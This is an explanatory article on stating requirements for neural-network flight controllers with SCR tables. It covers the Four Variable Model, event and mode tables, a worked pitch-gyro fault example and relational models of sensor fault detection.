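# Tabular requirement specifications for neural network flight controllers

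## Neural networks in flight control and the need for a stated requirement

A flight control system turns the commands of a pilot or an autopilot into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces and engines. In many modern aircraft, software does much of this work. Since the 1990s engineers have tried neural networks for parts of it, often those that must handle damage, equipment failures or conditions the designers did not foresee. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers can build one without writing down what it must do. If they do not write this down, whoever has to approve the aircraft has little to check the network against. One way to state the requirement is a tabular specification, a set of tables with a precise mathematical meaning in which engineers define what the controller must do in each case.

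### The fly-by-wire loop

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electronic devices and a digital computer replace the mechanical linkage between the cockpit and the control surfaces. *Modeling the Fault Tolerant Capability of a Flight Control System* (Alexander, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2000) uses an F-16 as its example and divides such a system into four parts. The measurement subsystem contains the sensors and the electronics that condition their signals. The control panel holds the pilot's controls and displays. The flight control software takes input from both and sends commands to the actuator subsystem, which consists of the control surfaces, the power units that move them and the engines.

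Suppose the pilot pulls back on the stick to raise the nose. At the next pulse of its clock, the software reads the stick position and measurements of air pressures, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, accelerations, and the rates of roll, pitch and yaw. It then computes a new elevator deflection using the flight control law, a rule for computing the next commands from the current measurements, pilot inputs and commands. The elevator moves, the forces on the tail change, and the aircraft begins to pitch up. At the following pulse, the sensors measure the new motion and the computation starts again.

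The software has only measurements of the aircraft's state, not the true state. If a rate sensor reports a rotation that is not happening, the control law will still move a control surface to correct for it. The standard protection is to install three equivalent channels and compare them by a vote. Analytical redundancy, which checks different sensors against each other through known physical relations, can provide some of the same protection with less hardware.

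### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, the neurons. Each neuron turns its inputs into one number by means of a fixed curve, the activation function, and adjustable weights determine how much each number contributes to the result. The radial basis function network is among the simpler kinds, and control engineers often use it to estimate effects that their model of the aircraft leaves out. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, give a formula that for a single output comes to

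y(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + … + wₙμₙ(x), with μᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

Here x is the list of inputs, such as sensor readings. Each neuron i has a centre cᵢ, a point in the space of possible inputs, and a width σᵢ. Its response μᵢ equals 1 when the input is at the centre and falls along a bell curve as the input moves away. The network multiplies each response by its weight wᵢ and adds the products.

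A simple example has one input and two neurons, with centres at 0 and 10, both widths at 5, and weights of 2 and −1. The output is about 1.86 at input 0 and about 0.61 at input 5. At input 40 both bell curves are nearly zero, so the output is zero to seven decimal places. The formula gives this result because no neurons are nearby, not because anyone chose zero as the right answer for that input.

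Training sets the network's weights. The engineer collects examples, each pairing an input with the output the network should produce. For each example, an algorithm computes the network's output, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole collection until the error stops falling. A well-known theorem guarantees that a network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function, given enough neurons and suitable weights, but it does not guarantee that a particular training run will find those weights.

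A frozen network keeps its weights after training, so it computes the same function in flight as it did in ground tests. A network that learns online keeps changing its weights in operation, typically in response to the difference between the motion the controller commanded and the motion the sensors measure. One controller can combine both approaches. In *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, O'Connell, Cho and colleagues trained a deep network offline to supply a fixed set of basis functions for small multirotor aircraft. These functions play a similar role to the bell curves above, and the controller updated only the weights on them in flight. A separate estimator identified which motor had failed. In flight tests, the system identified a failed motor and redistributed control among the others in under one second, and it reduced path-following error by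 up to 48 per cent compared with the baseline controller.

Online learning undermines the usual argument from testing. As Alexander and colleagues point out, statistical claims about tested software assume that it will behave in the field as it did under test, and a network that keeps learning violates that assumption. In training, improvement means that some error measure converges, but a network can converge while its outputs move outside what the requirement allows. It could pass every test and fail later without any component having broken.

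### How far networks have flown

A neural network can estimate a quantity that a sensor normally measures, which could keep the control law working after the sensor fails. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*, trained a network to infer airspeed and angle of attack from vibrations in a vehicle's skin, without the pitot tube that usually measures airspeed. On held-out data, the mean error was below 2.27 metres per second for speed and was 0.44 degrees for angle. The data came from 16 wind tunnel runs, and the held-out data were intervals from the middle of those same runs. The result is therefore evidence that the network can interpolate within the conditions it was trained on, but the experiment did not test it in any other flight condition.

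Networks that correct a control law after damage have a longer flight record. An aircraft's motion can be written as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is its state and u is the command. Damage changes f and g. In indirect control, a network estimates the new f and g, and a conventional formula turns the estimates into a command. In direct control, the network itself produces the command g⁻¹(ẋ_d − f) that would give the desired motion ẋ_d. NASA and Boeing tried both on a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2009, as Emami and colleagues recount. In the first flights, networks with fixed weights estimated the aircraft's stability and control characteristics. Flights in 2003 added online learning, but the flight controls did not make full use of the resulting model. From 2006, an online network contributed directly to the commands. It improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. With control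 surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch control to occasional roll oscillations that the pilot's corrections reinforced. Later refinements helped, and the programme ended when the aircraft was retired.

Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022) conclude in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* that the complexity of such designs and their unpredictable behaviour under unexpected faults are serious concerns, especially with people on board. In its next programme, NASA looked for simpler adaptive methods that engineers could verify.

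A third use of neural networks is choosing a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, periodically selects one of five advisories: no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Its original form looks up the advisory in tables that occupy more than two gigabytes, too much for older avionics. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, examine a replacement made of 45 frozen networks that approximate the tables in about three megabytes.

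More recent controllers of this kind often come from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a controller, usually a deep neural network, to collect as much numerical reward as possible over many simulated flights. Some have been tested only in simulation, and others have flown. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a path-following controller for a small drone and leaves flight tests to future work. The controller in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) steered a real aircraft against virtual targets, in six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one, after early flights against a physical target had proved difficult.

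AI agents have also flown full-size fighters. DARPA (2026), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests, with a pilot on board who could use a switch to return the aircraft to human control. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights of the X-62, an experimental fighter, using live data from an infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) dates these flights to April. DARPA and Lockheed Martin both refer to an "AI agent" and do not specify a neural network, so the flights are evidence about machine-generated control in general. They do show that the question of what such a controller must do now arises outside the laboratory.

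### Where training data stop

A training set specifies the right output only for the inputs it contains, but the network also produces outputs for inputs between and beyond them. Clavière and colleagues call example data a "pointwise, non-comprehensive" specification. Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a reward, but its simulated flights also cover only some situations. In training, the interceptor's engagement ended when it reached the target. In real flight, the aircraft flew through the virtual target and, in some engagements, manoeuvred aggressively to find it again. Training can't establish whether this was a fault, because no training flight continued past the target, so someone has to state what the aircraft should do after a pass.

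Engineers have often proposed learning controllers for the situations that are hardest to describe in advance. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues mention "unknown, changing, or poorly defined operating environments", and hold that such controllers must still be proven highly safe and reliable before safety-critical use. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) list "undefined specifications" among the gaps that hold back the verification of adaptive flight control. Before flying an online-learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, they wrote 15 requirements for it. The controller uses a quadratic function instead of a neural network. Several of the requirements call for "acceptable" behaviour, for example when the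 model of the aircraft is uncertain. That wording can guide an engineer who reads a plot after the flight, but a computer cannot apply it until someone replaces "acceptable" with a condition on measurable quantities.

Clavière and colleagues hold that for most networks nobody can write a correct and comprehensive specification of the expected behaviour, and that training would not guarantee conformity even if somebody did. This is a serious objection to specifying a network's behaviour. They therefore analyse the aircraft and its controller together and try to show that no dangerous state is reachable. This approach also needs a stated requirement, in their case that the other aircraft never comes within 500 feet, but the requirement applies to the motion of the aircraft instead of the output of the network. A requirement can also be useful without being comprehensive, provided that it is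 clear which cases it covers.

Requirements therefore need to be kept separate from designs. A requirement states what must be true of the result, and a design is one way to achieve it. For example, "After a pitch-rate sensor fails, the substitute value must stay within a given margin of the true pitch rate" is a requirement, while the number of neurons, their centres and their weights are part of the design. Alexander and colleagues observe that, for a given set of sensor readings, many sequences of actions will keep an aircraft manoeuvrable, because they differ from moment to moment but have the same combined effect over time. A specification that prescribed one of these sequences would reject good controllers. It would also force its writers to guess what the network's designer had in mind, and a check is more useful when the people who write it work independently of the people who build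 the system.

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. It may be an expert who studies a recording, a second program or a formula. Held-out training data can serve as an oracle for a network, but only at the recorded points. An executable specification states the requirement in a form that a computer can run on any input within its scope, to obtain either the required output or a verdict on the network's output. Engineers can then generate new flights, with faults at moments that no training example contains, and use the specification to judge the results. However, if the specification is wrong about a case, a network that agrees with it there will pass.

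The main example below is an early attempt to build such an oracle for a neural network. Alexander and colleagues, one from the company Azimuth and four from West Virginia University, presented it at a NASA workshop on formal methods in June 2000. NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center funded the work as part of a project that, according to *An application of relational algebra* (2003), investigated how to certify an adaptive flight control system that tolerates sensor faults. A radial basis function network for that task was being built at the same time. The group set out to write the network's requirements in SCR (Software Cost Reduction), a method from the US Naval Research Laboratory that defines each output of a system by a table, and to run the tables as the oracle when testing the network.

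## How an SCR table is written and read

SCR began in the late 1970s, when David Parnas and researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory reconstructed the existing flight program of the Navy's A-7 aircraft to test whether software engineering principles would work on a practical system. Their 1978 requirements document defined the value of every output the program had to produce as a mathematical function of the state and history of the environment. The group introduced a tabular notation to write these functions precisely and compactly.

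The group also set criteria for judging such a document (Heitmeyer, *Software Cost Reduction*, 2002). One was completeness, meaning that any program that satisfies every statement in the document should be acceptable to its users. A test oracle must be complete in the same sense. Another criterion was freedom from implementation bias, so that the document would not favour one design over another.

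Grumman then applied the method to the flight program of the A-6 aircraft, Bell Laboratories to the telephone network, and Ontario Hydro to safety-critical parts of the Darlington nuclear power plant in Canada. In 1994 Lockheed used a version called CoRE for the flight program of its C-130J aircraft. The C-130J requirements fill more than 1,000 tables, and the program has over 250,000 lines of Ada code. This shows that engineers can describe a program of that size in tables, and Heitmeyer takes it as proof that the method scales. However, the account includes no measure of how many errors the tables prevented, and it comes from the laboratory that developed the method.

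By the time Heitmeyer's *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements* appeared in 2007, more than 200 organisations had downloaded the laboratory's SCR tools, and Lockheed Martin had used them in practice for many years. Alexander and colleagues, who chose SCR for the neural network project, cited earlier specifications of an autopilot and some space shuttle functions.

### Four variables and four relations

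In 1995 Parnas and Jan Madey published the Four Variable Model, which gave the method a general mathematical basis. It separates quantities in the world from the numbers that software handles. Monitored variables are quantities in the environment that the system observes, and controlled variables are quantities that it must set. Input variables are the values the software reads from sensors, and output variables are the values it writes to actuators. Four relations connect these sets. The last column of the table below illustrates them with aircraft pitch control.

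| Relation | Connects | Content | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | monitored and controlled variables | constraints that physics and the environment impose | how an elevator deflection changes the pitch rate |
| REQ | monitored and controlled variables | what the system must bring about | the deflection required for a given stick position and pitch rate |
| IN | monitored and input variables | how accurately the sensors must measure | the permitted error of the pitch-rate gyro |
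| OUT | output and controlled variables | how accurately the actuators must respond | the permitted error of the elevator position |

Engineers first write NAT and REQ as if the system could measure and compute everything perfectly, then use IN and OUT to state the tolerances. This keeps details about particular devices out of the main requirement. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw add a relation called SOFT, which links input variables directly to output variables and gives the requirement on the software alone.

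A simplified safety injection system for a nuclear plant serves as the standard example in this literature. The system adds coolant to the reactor core when water pressure falls below a threshold called Low. NAT includes the assumption that the pressure lies between 0 and 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Suppose three sensors measure it and return the readings w₁, w₂ and w₃. IN might require every sensor to be accurate to within 1 psi:

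|WaterPres − wᵢ| ≤ 1 for i = 1, 2, 3.

It might instead require this only of their average:

|WaterPres − (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3| ≤ 1.

When the true pressure is 900 psi, readings of 904, 896 and 900 satisfy the requirement on the average but violate the one on individual sensors. Whoever writes IN must therefore decide whether one sensor's error may cancel another's.

Sensor failures usually come last in this process. *Applying the SCR Requirements Method to the Light Control Case Study* (Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, 2000) specifies the lighting of an office. It starts with the ideal behaviour, then adds the devices that measure and control the lighting, and finally adds the response to malfunctions. The motion detector and outdoor light sensor each have an extra input that becomes true when the device malfunctions, and a light on a control panel indicates the malfunction.

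A fault-tolerance function for an aircraft cannot rely on such an input, because it must detect when a sensor has failed. Alexander and colleagues therefore drew the system boundary differently. For a flight parameter Y, they treated the sensor reading as the monitored variable, mY, and the parameter's actual value as the controlled variable, cY. The sensors then belong to the environment, and REQ relates their readings to the values the function must output.

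### Conditions and events

At any moment the specified system is in some state, which assigns one value to each variable. A condition is true or false of a single state: "WaterPres < Low" is an example. An event compares two successive states. The notation @T(c) stands for the event that condition c becomes true, and a WHEN clause can restrict it:

@T(c) WHEN d = ¬c ∧ c′ ∧ d.

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A prime marks a condition in the new state, and a condition without a prime refers to the old state. The event occurs if c was false, c is now true, and d was true beforehand. In the safety injection system an operator can block the coolant with a switch called Block and undo this with a switch called Reset. The event @T(Block = On) WHEN Reset = Off then expands to

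Block ≠ On ∧ Block′ = On ∧ Reset = Off.

Two further abbreviations are common. @F(c) means that c becomes false, and @C(x) means that the variable x has changed its value.

The event @T(c) occurs only at the moment c becomes true. If the pressure stays below Low for an hour, @T(WaterPres < Low) occurs once, at the start of that hour. A requirement that must hold throughout the hour needs a condition, or a named mode that the system enters when the event occurs.

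The formula also uses the value of d only in the old state. Atlee and Gannon had proposed a stricter definition in which d must be true in the new state as well. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw point out that the two definitions agree when c and d concern independent inputs and only one input changes at a time. They keep the looser definition because the stricter one makes some events needlessly complicated to write, though they see advantages in offering both.

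SCR uses the operator DUR for requirements that depend on how long a condition has been true. Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj give an example in which c becomes true at time 10 and stays true. At time 15, DUR(c) is 5, so the condition DUR(c) > 8 is false. At time 25, DUR(c) is 15, so the condition is true. In the lighting system, an event of this form changes an office from "temporarily empty" to "unoccupied" when it has been empty for longer than a set time.

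### The three kinds of table

Each SCR table defines one dependent variable, which may be a controlled variable, a term or a mode class. A term is a named intermediate value that saves the writer from repeating a long expression. A mode class divides the possible states of the system into named modes, exactly one of which holds at any moment. In the original A-7 document, the mode class for weapons broke this rule because it had no value when no weapon was allocated. A later formal version by Stuart Faulk added a mode called None for this case.

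A condition table gives the value of a variable for each combination of mode and condition. The value depends only on the present state. In the safety injection system, a condition table defines injection as on if the pressure mode is TooLow and the operator has not overridden injection, and off otherwise.

An event table gives the changes in a variable. The safety injection system uses one for the term Overridden, which is true while the operator's block is in force:

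| Mode of Pressure | Event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| High | Never | @F(Pressure = High) |
| TooLow, Permitted | @T(Block = On) WHEN Reset = Off | @T(Pressure = High) OR @T(Reset = On) |
| Overridden′ = | true | false |

The bottom row holds the new values, and the cells above each value hold the events that produce it. The middle cell of the second row is read as "If Pressure is TooLow or Permitted, and Block becomes On when Reset is Off, Overridden becomes true." The entry "Never" means that no event in that mode leads to the value below it; older papers print "False" there. If an event occurs that the table does not list, Overridden keeps its old value. This lets the writer leave out the many events that do not matter, but a reader cannot tell from the table whether an event was left out on purpose or by mistake.

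A mode transition table is an event table for a mode class. Each row gives the old mode, the event and the new mode for one transition. Layouts differ, and Chechik's *SC(R)³* gives each condition its own column and fills the cells with @T, @F, t for true, f for false, or a dash where the condition is irrelevant. In its cruise control example, the row from Inactive to Cruise has t under Running, f under Toofast, Brake and Accel, and @T under the cruise button. This means that the cruise control goes from inactive to active when the driver presses the cruise button, provided the engine is running, the car is not going too fast and neither pedal is down. The grid makes it easy to see which conditions are irrelevant to a transition, but it needs a column for every condition, and Chechik's simplified notation has no terms.

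### A constructed example: one pitch-rate gyro

The tables and numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the West Virginia specification. An aircraft has one gyro that measures pitch rate. The computer can predict the gyro's reading from the other sensors, which is called analytical redundancy. The computer must stop using the gyro as soon as its reading clearly disagrees with the prediction, but must report a fault only if the disagreement lasts.

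| Name | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| mQ | monitored variable | pitch rate that the gyro reports, in degrees per second |
| mPulse | monitored variable | number of clock pulses so far |
| Est | term | pitch rate that the other sensors predict |
| Residual | term | \|mQ − Est\| |
| Gyro | mode class | Trusted, Suspect or Failed; initially Trusted |
| Count | term | clock pulses since Gyro last became Suspect, from 0 to 3; initially 0 |
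| cQ | controlled variable | validated pitch rate |
| cReport | controlled variable | fault report: None or PitchGyro |

The other sensors' readings are also monitored variables, and the example does not specify the formula that computes Est from them. The prefixes m and c follow a convention described by Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, which also puts t before a term and mc before a mode class. The example omits those two prefixes to keep the names short.

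The mode transition table for Gyro has three rows.

| Old mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | @T(Residual > 5) | Suspect |
| Suspect | @T(Residual ≤ 5) | Trusted |
| Suspect | @C(mPulse) WHEN Count = 2 | Failed |

The top row means that if Gyro is Trusted and Residual rises above 5 degrees per second, Gyro becomes Suspect. The bottom row means that if Gyro is Suspect and a clock pulse arrives when two have already passed, Gyro becomes Failed. This happens at the third pulse after Gyro enters Suspect. No row starts from Failed, so Gyro stays Failed even if the gyro's readings return to normal.

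An event table defines Count.

| Mode of Gyro | Event | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | @T(Gyro = Suspect) | Never |
| Suspect | Never | @C(mPulse) |
| Failed | Never | Never |
| Count′ = | 0 | Count + 1 |

The left column gives the mode before the event. The row for Trusted means "If Gyro was Trusted and becomes Suspect, Count becomes 0." The row for Suspect means "If Gyro was Suspect and a clock pulse arrives, Count goes up by one."

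Two condition tables define what the function must deliver. The first gives the validated pitch rate.

| Mode of Gyro | Condition | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | True | False |
| Suspect, Failed | False | True |
| cQ = | mQ | Est |

"True" in a cell means the value at the bottom of the column applies throughout the modes in that row, and "False" means it never applies in those modes. The second row means that cQ equals Est when Gyro is Suspect or Failed.

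The other condition table gives the fault report.

| Mode of Gyro | Condition | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, Suspect | True | False |
| Failed | False | True |
| cReport = | None | PitchGyro |

Its second row reads: "If Gyro is Failed, the fault report names the pitch gyro."

Each table is shorthand for a formula. For the mode class the formula is

- Gyro′ = Suspect if Gyro = Trusted ∧ Residual ≤ 5 ∧ Residual′ > 5;
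- Gyro′ = Trusted if Gyro = Suspect ∧ Residual > 5 ∧ Residual′ ≤ 5;
- Gyro′ = Failed if Gyro = Suspect ∧ mPulse′ ≠ mPulse ∧ Count = 2;
- Gyro′ = Gyro otherwise.

The formula shows two consequences that are easy to miss in the prose requirement. The first transition requires Residual to have been 5 or less in the old state, so if the system starts in Trusted with a residual of 8, Gyro will remain Trusted until the residual falls to 5 or less and rises again. The specification therefore also has to require a residual of at most 5 at the start. Intermittent faults can also go unreported, because each return to Trusted restarts the count. A gyro that keeps disagreeing for two pulses and then briefly agreeing will never appear in the fault report. The people who know the aircraft should decide whether that is acceptable, and they can do so before anyone trains a network.

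Counting pulses ties the requirement to the moments when the flight computer runs. The writer could instead have measured the delay in seconds, with an event such as @T(DUR(Residual > 5) > k) for some constant k.

### From separate tables to one state machine

Together the tables describe a state machine. Heitmeyer writes it as Σ = (S, S₀, Eᵐ, T), where S is the set of possible states, S₀ is the set of initial states, Eᵐ is the set of monitored events, which are changes in monitored variables, and T is the transform. Given the current state s and a monitored event e, T yields the next state, s′ = T(e, s). T is the combined effect of all the table functions and is not written directly. The variables' definitions determine the order in which a computer must apply those functions.

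This order depends on which new values each table needs. A condition table refers to the new state throughout, as Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues (2005), in *Tools for constructing requirements specifications*, explain. An event table needs the new values of the variables inside its @T, @F or @C expressions, but for a WHEN clause the old values are enough. For the gyro this gives the order

mQ, mPulse and the other readings → Est → Residual → Gyro → Count → cQ and cReport.

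The definitions must not be circular. Gyro and Count each appear in the other's table, but Gyro's table mentions Count only after WHEN, so a computer can find the new mode from the old count and then the new count from the new mode. If the event that leads to Failed were @T(Count = 3), the new mode and the new count would each depend on the other, and the specification would break the SCR rules.

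Under the One Input Assumption, exactly one monitored variable changes at each step of the machine. Under the Synchrony Assumption, the system finishes responding to one monitored event before it processes the next. The gyro example relies on the One Input Assumption. In Suspect, a fall in the residual leads to Trusted and a third clock pulse leads to Failed, so the table would prescribe two different modes if both happened in the same step. The assumption prevents this because Residual does not depend on mPulse, so the two events require changes to different monitored variables.

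A reader can use these rules to work through the tables by hand. The following run starts with a gyro reading of 2 and a prediction of 1.

| Change | Residual | Gyro | Count | cQ | cReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start: mQ = 2, Est = 1 | 1 | Trusted | 0 | 2 | None |
| mQ becomes 9 | 8 | Suspect | 0 | 1 | None |
| clock pulse | 8 | Suspect | 1 | 1 | None |
| clock pulse | 8 | Suspect | 2 | 1 | None |
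| another sensor changes, Est becomes 2 | 7 | Suspect | 2 | 2 | None |
| clock pulse | 7 | Failed | 3 | 2 | PitchGyro |
| mQ becomes 2 | 0 | Failed | 3 | 2 | PitchGyro |

When the reading jumps to 9, the validated rate switches to the prediction in the same step. The fault report comes only at the third pulse. In the last step the gyro reading matches the prediction again, but cQ still equals Est because Gyro remains Failed.

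Both assumptions simplify the real aircraft. A flight computer that reads its sensors at each clock pulse will often find that several have changed. Esterel, a programming language with a similar idea of synchrony, allows several inputs to change in one step, but an SCR specification has to take the changes one after another, and the order can matter. Suppose the aircraft pitches up sharply, and between two pulses the gyro's reading rises from 2 to 9 degrees per second and the prediction from 1 to 8. The two differ by only 1 degree per second before and after. If the tables receive the new gyro reading first, the residual is briefly 8 and Gyro becomes Suspect, then returns to Trusted when the new prediction arrives. The tables report no fault, but for one step cQ is 1 while the aircraft is pitching at about 9 degrees per second. Anyone comparing a network with the tables therefore has to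 wait until the tables have processed all the changes from one pulse.

The Synchrony Assumption leaves out response time, and the 1996 model also treats continuous quantities as discrete, so a pitch rate would be a whole number of, say, hundredths of a degree per second. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw prefer to define this ideal behaviour first, because it is easier to state and reason about, and to specify timing and precision separately. The tables above require cQ to equal Est exactly whenever the gyro is not trusted. A trained network will rarely reproduce a number exactly, so a usable requirement also needs a margin around Est, as well as a limit on how late the value may arrive.

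## How tolerance of sensor faults is stated as relations

The gyro example took Est, the pitch rate estimated from the other sensors, as given. In a real aircraft, an engineer has to derive it from the laws of flight, and it is never exact. Its accuracy limits which faults a flight computer can detect. If a specification requires more than this accuracy allows, no controller can satisfy it, with or without a neural network.

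### Three gyros, or one gyro and a model

Suppose three identical gyros measure pitch rates of 3.1, 2.9 and −20 degrees per second. A voting routine rejects the last value and uses the other two. This method, called physical redundancy, needs no knowledge of aerodynamics. Engineers can also reason about voting rigorously. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model* (Rushby, 1993) establishes conditions under which majority voting among replicated flight computers sends the actuators the same commands as a single computer that never fails. A theorem prover checked the result.

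Redundancy adds sensors, electronics, wiring and weight. Alexander and colleagues add that the complexity raises development and maintenance costs and can lower the reliability of the whole system, which redundancy is meant to improve. Identical copies also share their design faults. If a certain vibration causes a wrong reading in one gyro, it probably does so in all three, and the wrong value then wins the vote. Channels of different design avoid this but add still more cost and complexity.

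Elements that the channels share are another weak point. *Ultrareliable, fault-tolerant control systems* warns that they limit the reliability a system can achieve and can disable its fault tolerance entirely. It proposes independent channels that run different versions of the program on dissimilar hardware. The selection logic can also cause problems. According to *Evolution of shuttle avionics redundancy management/fault tolerance*, engineers developing the Space Shuttle's filter for choosing among redundant inputs found potentially catastrophic interactions between the filter and the flight control system.

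Voting is also limited once one gyro of three has failed, because a disagreement between the remaining two reveals a fault but not which gyro has it. Analytical redundancy uses a prediction from other kinds of sensor, which can identify the faulty gyro. If the prediction is good enough, the aircraft may not need the extra gyros.

A textbook relation shows how it works. In symmetric flight with the wings level, the pitch rate Q satisfies

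Q = dα/dt + a/V,

where α is the angle of attack, V is the airspeed and a is the acceleration perpendicular to the flight path. Take an aircraft at 200 metres per second with a equal to 7 metres per second squared and α increasing by 1 degree per second. Then a/V is 0.035 radians per second, or about 2 degrees per second, so the aircraft must be pitching up at about 3 degrees per second. If its only pitch gyro reports −20, the residual is 23.

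Analytical redundancy reduces the need for extra hardware but requires more modelling. The airplane used for fly-by-wire research also carried an early fault detection algorithm based on this method. Alexander and colleagues report that the algorithm performed adequately in flight, but coped poorly with modelling errors and required so much modelling that development stalled. In *Signal Processing in Local Sensor Validation*, Yung (1992) similarly criticized conventional sensor failure detection for requiring precise process models and a great deal of central computing power. His alternative checks the sensor's own signal for signs of failure and needs no model of the process being measured.

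Analytical redundancy also misses some faults that voting handles. It does not protect against failure of the computer that does the checking or the data bus that carries the readings, and it cannot replace a sensor if the remaining ones do not provide enough information to reconstruct the lost quantity. Alexander and colleagues would keep physical redundancy for those cases and use analytical redundancy to remove duplicate hardware elsewhere. This requires engineers to work out in advance which faults the model can reveal.

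### One relation for the whole loop

For that analysis, Alexander and colleagues start from a published non-linear model of the F-16. Its state x has twelve components: three linear velocities, three angular velocities, three attitude angles, the north and east positions, and the altitude. The aircraft's sensors measure ten quantities: static and total pressure, angle of attack, sideslip angle, three accelerations, and three angular rates.

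The group describes every part of the loop as a relation, the set of all combinations of values that the part permits. A function would be too strict because, with gusts, simplifications and measurement errors, the same command does not always produce exactly the same motion. Five relations matter for checking the sensors.

| Relation | Part of the loop | From | To | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
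| O | output interface | command in software, û | electrical command, u | output error |
| A | actuators | u | forces and moments, c | actuator dynamics and errors |
| P | aircraft | c | state, x | neglected dynamics and unknown inputs |
| M | sensors | x | measurements, y | sensor dynamics and errors |
| I | input interface | y | measurements in software, ŷ | rounding to digital values |

The quantity at the end of each row is the starting point of the next, which gives the chain

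û → u → c → x → y → ŷ.

The software has records of the two ends, û and ŷ, but no direct access to anything between them. It can still ask whether any values of u, c, x and y could have connected the recorded commands to the recorded measurements without breaking one of the five relations. If there are none, the record is inconsistent with a healthy aircraft. Alexander and colleagues assemble the five relations into one, which can be written

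R₉([û(tₖ), …, û(tₖ₋ₘ)], [ŷ(tₖ), …, ŷ(tₖ₋ₙ)], [ν(tₖ), …, ν(tₖ₋ₚ)]).

The subscript 9 is only a label. The time tₖ is the current clock pulse, and m, n and p set how far back each record goes. The symbol ν stands for the uncertainties from all five parts. The relation must cover a history because an elevator command affects the pitch rate only after a delay, and even the simple formula above needs two successive values of α to calculate α's rate of change.

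The five relations do not include the flight control law. The record contains the commands the software sent, so the check does not depend on how the software computed them and applies equally to a conventional law and a neural network. The relations also omit the sensors on the pilot's controls, which cannot be checked this way because no law of flight predicts where a pilot will hold the stick.

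When a gyro fails, its output stops depending on the aircraft's motion as M requires, and the combined relation may no longer hold. Alexander and colleagues use this to define three properties. A system has the redundancy for detection if the fault produces an inconsistency with the model. It has the redundancy for identification if the fault leaves a distinct signature in the record of commands and measurements, which is possible because each component enters the relations in a different place. Accommodation also requires a control algorithm that keeps the aircraft responsive without the failed component.

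### What a failed gyro reports

The group required tolerance of faults in the roll, pitch and yaw rate gyros, because these measure motions too fast for a pilot to control unaided. Each gyro senses rotation through the Coriolis effect on a vibrating element. It measures up to 90 degrees per second in either direction, with a bandwidth of 18 hertz. The group simulated three failures and recorded the output.

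| Fault mode | Output (volts) | Reading in software (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | 2.0 to 2.5 | −22 to 0 |
| Loss of power | 0 | −90 |
| Loss of ground reference | 12 | 90 |

A pitch gyro that loses power outputs −90 degrees per second, the end of its range. If the accelerometers and the angle-of-attack sensor indicate nearly level flight, this reading strongly contradicts them, and even a crude limit on plausible pitch rates would catch it. An extreme reading from the roll gyro is less conclusive, because a fighter can roll faster than 90 degrees per second, which would also push a healthy gyro to the end of its range.

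The voltages help with that problem. If 2.5 volts represents zero, the row for loss of signal implies about 44 degrees per second for each volt. 0 volts would then mean −110 degrees per second and 12 volts more than 400, so the software values of −90 and 90 are probably limits at which the conversion stops. A healthy gyro at −90 degrees per second would put out roughly 0.45 volts. A check on the raw voltage could therefore distinguish a gyro without power from a very fast roll, but a network that receives only the converted reading does not have this information.

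Loss of signal is harder to detect because the readings it produces also occur in normal flight. An aircraft that has just started to descend may well pitch at −10 degrees per second. In steady flight the true rate is close to zero, so a reading of zero from a failed gyro is correct. No check on the reading alone can find this fault. It can be detected only when the aircraft's rotation differs from the reading, which depends on what the pilot does after the failure.

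### Regions of readings

Alexander and colleagues divide the space of all possible combinations of readings into regions. The innermost region contains the combinations that fit the model exactly. A larger region around it contains those that fit within measurement error and process uncertainty. Each fault mode has its own region, which may overlap the larger fault-free region and the regions of other fault modes.

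In the notation of the previous section, mY and mU are the sensor readings and actuator inputs, and cY and cU are their actual values. The regions are then

- R = {((mY, mU), (cY, cU)) | p(mY, mU, cY, cU)}, the exact fault-free case;
- R′ = {((mY, mU), (cY, cU)) | q(mY, mU, cY, cU, η, ξ)}, the fault-free case with measurement error η and process uncertainty ξ;
- Fᵢ = {(mY, mU) | fᵢ(mY, mU)}, the readings that fault mode i can produce.

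The letters p, q and fᵢ stand for conditions the specifier must supply. In the paper, fault i is detectable only if the sets Fᵢ and R have no members in common (Fᵢ ∩ R = ∅).

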